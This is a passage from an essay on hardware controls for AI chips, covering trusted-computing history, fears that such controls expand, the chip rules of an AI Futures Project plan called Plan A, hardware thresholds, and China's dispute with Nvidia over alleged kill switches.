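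The override would make attestation useless for an AI treaty, because the owner is the party that inspectors need to check. A company with 16,000 chips could use it to attest that they were running an approved model while they ran a forbidden one. The override still makes sense for a home computer, whose owner hasn't agreed to any inspection.

### What the designers replied, and what happened

In *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium*, Peter Biddle (2002) replied for Microsoft that the owner of a Palladium machine would keep full control of it and could run any program, and that Palladium's security did not depend on blocking software. Biddle rejected a comparison with the Clipper chip, because Microsoft would publish Palladium's core code and outsiders would find any backdoor in it, but conceded that only time would show whether Microsoft's intentions matched its stated goals.

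In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), IBM researcher David Safford pointed out that the TPM only responded to requests and could not control what a computer ran. Its designers had not tried to protect it from its owner, which would be a strange omission if they had wanted to restrict that owner. Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", but argued that blaming the TPM for it was like blaming encryption because terrorists use it.

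Both were largely right about their own products. Anderson's 2003 text describes the chip as a passive monitor, as Safford had insisted. But neither could guarantee what banks, film studios or governments would later demand from computers with these features. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, warned about the same technology in 2002 in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He has since added notes on how it turned out, and is candid about the predictions that failed.

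| Fear | What happened |
|---|---|
| PCs would enforce copy protection through the TPM | Stallman called the TPM a total failure for this purpose in 2015, but wrote in 2022 that its successor could do it |
| Services would turn away people who had changed their software | This happened on phones. Some banking apps refuse to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android |
| Devices would refuse unapproved operating systems | This happened on many phones and consoles, but most PCs still accept other systems |
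| Courts and governments would erase documents everywhere | This has not happened on the scale Anderson described |
| Turning the technology off would be intolerable by 2008 | This did not happen on PCs |

The fears came true mainly on devices that a single company controlled from the start. Banks and Google also put pressure on GrapheneOS users without any government order. This is closer to Schoen's warning about "voluntary" attestation than to Anderson's account of courts and secret police.

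### The argument from expansion

People who object to controls on AI chips often accept a rule against secret training runs but fear the rules that might follow. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A mechanism that enforces one rule can enforce others.
2. Once the mechanism exists, governments or companies will want to use it for other rules.
3. Nothing technical will stop them.
4. Controls on a few large developers will therefore spread to what ordinary people run.

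How easily a mechanism could be put to other uses depends on its design. A guarantee processor is meant to accept new rules, so the worry applies to it fully. A location check measures a delay and cannot identify a model, though the firmware that performs it could later receive other functions. The embedded off-switch only counts operations, but the authority that renews its licences can attach any condition to renewal.

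Nvidia already has some power to decide what may run on its chips because it signs their firmware, but it cannot make owners install an update. A new mechanism therefore adds most to an authority's power if it also forces owners to update.

There is good evidence that authorities will want further restrictions. The agencies behind the Clipper chip saw a need for a wider encryption law before the public knew about the chip. Google added developer registration to Android years after people had bought phones without it. But authorities do not always get the rules they want. Congress rejected the encryption law, and the Chip Security Act became looser as it moved through the House.

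The claim that nothing technical will stop them is too strong, as the safeguards below show, but it is close to true if a single authority holds the keys. Even then, courts, voters and customers could stop the expansion, as they did with Clipper. Expansion is therefore a serious risk but not inevitable. That risk is a reason to choose mechanisms that can do only one thing, even if a flexible one would be more useful.

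### Plan A's rules for chips

The fear of expansion came up again in July 2026 with Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, until 2040. Under the plan, all AI research would be public, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

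Critics called its chip rules Orwellian. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends them and lists what they would require:

- Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres would need strong protection against cyberattacks.
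- Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they ran.
- The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Until that was ready, governments might use cruder kill switches.

Alexander compares this with American rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Most people never notice the rules, though Alexander admits that doctors and patients do, through extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

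Alexander expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, and the chip industry to move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. These informal percentiles draw on guesses by a chip expert, an AI model and Alexander himself, which put the industry anywhere from the 75th to the 97th percentile under Plan A.

Much of this oversight also exists already, according to Alexander. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules on selling certain chips to China, which required chip makers to check their customers' identities and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Alexander saw little protest. After a mass shooting in Canada that February, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to report the attacker's ChatGPT conversations to the police. Plan A would reduce surveillance of this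 kind by prohibiting companies from keeping most such conversations.

The comparison with drugs works well for registration and inspections but poorly for the halting software. A drug regulator can close a factory, but it can't make the pills in people's cupboards stop working. Alexander's essay answers the charge of surveillance more fully than the worry about control. It stresses that Congress, and not only the president, would help set the pace of AI development, but a power to halt chips "at any time" leaves Congress little chance to vote before someone uses it.

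The paperwork would also miss some chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centres. If the world has about 20 million AI chips, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000, nearly twenty times the number owned by the company with 16,000 chips. Inspections of registered buildings would not find them. If governments used searches and informants instead, the closest parallel in drug policy would be the police raids that Alexander himself says followed the ban on cocaine.

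### Open models under Plan A

Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but says that nobody would search computers for existing models. The researchers could keep Kimi K3, but companies would stop making successors to it.

The ban on open weights might be a smaller loss than it seems. Training a recent open-weight model costs upwards of $100 million, and Alexander doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion. Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models instead of the weights, so that anyone with enough computing power could build an equivalent. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

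This would protect competition among companies better than it would protect the four researchers, who can run a model that someone else trained but cannot use a published method to train their own. Alexander also sees a political danger that a government might adopt the ban on open weights without the rules that spread power around. This worry is more specific than the argument from expansion, because the government would only need to leave out parts of the plan, not add to it.

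### When rules reach the home computer

Alexander says Plan A would not require a licence for a phone or laptop. Its rules apply to chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000. Linking ordinary devices together to train a model works badly, and the largest successful training run across multiple sites reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. The project estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

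The plan might restrict consumer devices if their production were heading for about twice today's level. Governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander describes this as a response to an economic boom caused by AI, and suggests it may never be necessary without one. But by Alexander's figures, production would double by the mid-2030s even at current growth rates, and Plan A runs to 2040, so the plan seems likely to involve restrictions on consumer hardware.

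Many of the essay's readers objected most to this part. One builds home computers from cheap used server equipment and feared having to register them or give them up. The same reader did not want a chip at home that restricted what its owner could do, even if it never reported anything. Privacy protections would not answer that objection, because it is about control.

Other readers doubted that a manufacturer could build a chip that runs games but cannot train AI. Both rely on multiplying matrices, they argued, so the chip would have to either do less mathematics or detect what its calculations were for. Defenders replied that data-centre chips are far more specialised than gaming cards, and that laws often set arbitrary cutoffs on a continuous range. Nvidia's mining limiter gives the sceptics some support, since it had to recognise only one public algorithm and still failed. A more practical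 approach might be to limit how fast consumer chips can exchange data with each other. This would hamper large training runs without affecting games, but it would do little to stop someone from running a model on one machine.

Readers also predicted a cycle in which chip makers would design products just below the legal limit, developers would train AI on them, and regulators would lower the limit. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* gives this some support, finding that replacing data-centre GPUs with consumer GPUs could be technically feasible. It predicts that Chinese companies' interest in consumer GPUs will depend largely on whether China can make enough AI chips of its own.

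### Safeguards against new rules

Designers have suggested several ways to keep a control on AI chips from spreading. Each protects against a different abuse.

#### Approval by several parties

Requiring several parties to sign each new rule keeps a single government from acting alone, and it also protects well against theft. Suppose five parties each hold a key, any three can change the rules, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is

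10 × 0.01^3 × 0.99^2 + 5 × 0.01^4 × 0.99 + 0.01^5 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key.

The calculation fails if one person can put pressure on all the key holders, as the Attorney General might have done with the holders of Clipper's two databases. Requiring several signatures also offers no protection against a rule that all the key holders want. Even rivals such as the American and Chinese governments might both want to restrict models that people can run without supervision. Citizens would be better protected if one of the signatures had to come from a court or another body with a duty to defend them, though rival governments might not accept a body they couldn't influence.

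#### Work that no rule can forbid

A manufacturer could also write a permanent exemption into the chip's read-only memory. The chip would check whether a job was exempt before applying any other rule and, if so, run it. The four researchers could then continue their work whatever an authority later decided.

Such a promise is only useful if a chip can check it, which rules out broad ones such as "never help a government spy on people". "Always run any job that uses eight chips or fewer" is much easier to check, because a chip can limit and count its connections. Even so, Aarne and Petrie think limits on future rules are probably infeasible at first.

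A government that wanted to keep Kimi K3 off single servers would not accept the eight-chip exemption. The exemption would also last only as long as the chips that have it. Frontier companies replace their chips within about four years, and a government could leave the exemption out of the next generation.

#### Proof without forced updates

If a device only proves claims about its work, its owner can refuse new rules and the chip will keep working. This is probably the best safeguard for treaties, where the parties mainly want evidence. It avoids both the remote shutdown and the expiring rules that give an authority power over the machine. Its weakness is that people who are free to refuse a check may still have no practical choice but to accept it. Schoen (2003) identified this problem in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, which told Intel that a similar opt-in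 policy was useful but could not prevent abuse. A government that promised never to force updates would also need laws to prevent banks and cloud companies from demanding them, since hardware cannot do this.

#### Hardware thresholds

A threshold exempts chips below a certain performance. It is easy to understand, and the manufacturer can apply it before anyone buys the chip, so owners of exempt machines reveal nothing. But a fixed threshold gradually takes in more people. Alexander says that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. If the H100 marked the threshold, the cost of reaching it after *n* years would be

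$40,000 × 0.7^*n*,

which is about $6,700 after five years and $2,300 after eight. By then, a rule written for data centres would cover expensive gaming computers.

The threshold could rise over time, as one of Alexander's readers proposed. It would have to rise about 43% a year to keep exempting whatever a fixed sum of money buys, because the same computing power costs about 30% less each year (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). After nine years, an exempt chip could be about 25 times as powerful as an H100. If its memory had grown at the same rate, one chip could hold all of Kimi K3.

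Lawmakers would have to choose whether to fix the threshold or raise it over time. A fixed threshold would keep dangerous amounts of computing power under control but would eventually cover home computers. Raising it would protect home users, but lawmakers would have to assume that what was dangerous in 2026 will be tolerable in 2035, perhaps because defences have improved. It seems better to make that choice openly at the start than to wait until falling prices have brought home computers up to the threshold.

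### When the owner is a state

Governments also buy chips, and they can fear foreign control of them as much as hobbyists do. In 2003, Anderson imagined an American president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more.

China made a similar accusation on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

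Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that they should never have them. He wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited Clipper as a lesson. He also distinguished kill switches from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the phone's owner controls.

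The argument about a single point of failure is sound, although Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in making it. Anyone who stole the keys to an off-switch could threaten every chip it controlled. Reber's case is strongest against a switch that works without the owner's knowledge and weaker against a licence that buyers know about, with keys divided among several parties, though some of the risk would remain.

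The Chinese regulator's suspicion was also reasonable in general, even if the specific accusation was wrong. Nvidia controls the keys that sign the H20's firmware, and nobody outside the company can easily prove that a finished chip has no hidden functions. The dispute shows that a control can backfire before it exists. When China summoned Nvidia, the Chip Security Act was only a bill, and it required location checks, not a remote shutdown. A government that expects foreign chips to gain a kill switch has a reason to build its own chips, which no foreign authority could control.

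Plan A would give each government a switch that could halt the other's chips if the other cheated. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The arrangement might be stable between two states that fear each other equally, provided that neither can secretly disconnect its own chips from the other's switch.

This arrangement does less for other countries. When Anderson told the two-button story in Berlin, a heckler asked about the button that turns off the PCs in Europe. Alexander says that middle powers would receive a share of computing power for joining Plan A, but as he describes the halting software, only the United States and China could use it. Either government could stop the chips in a French hospital.
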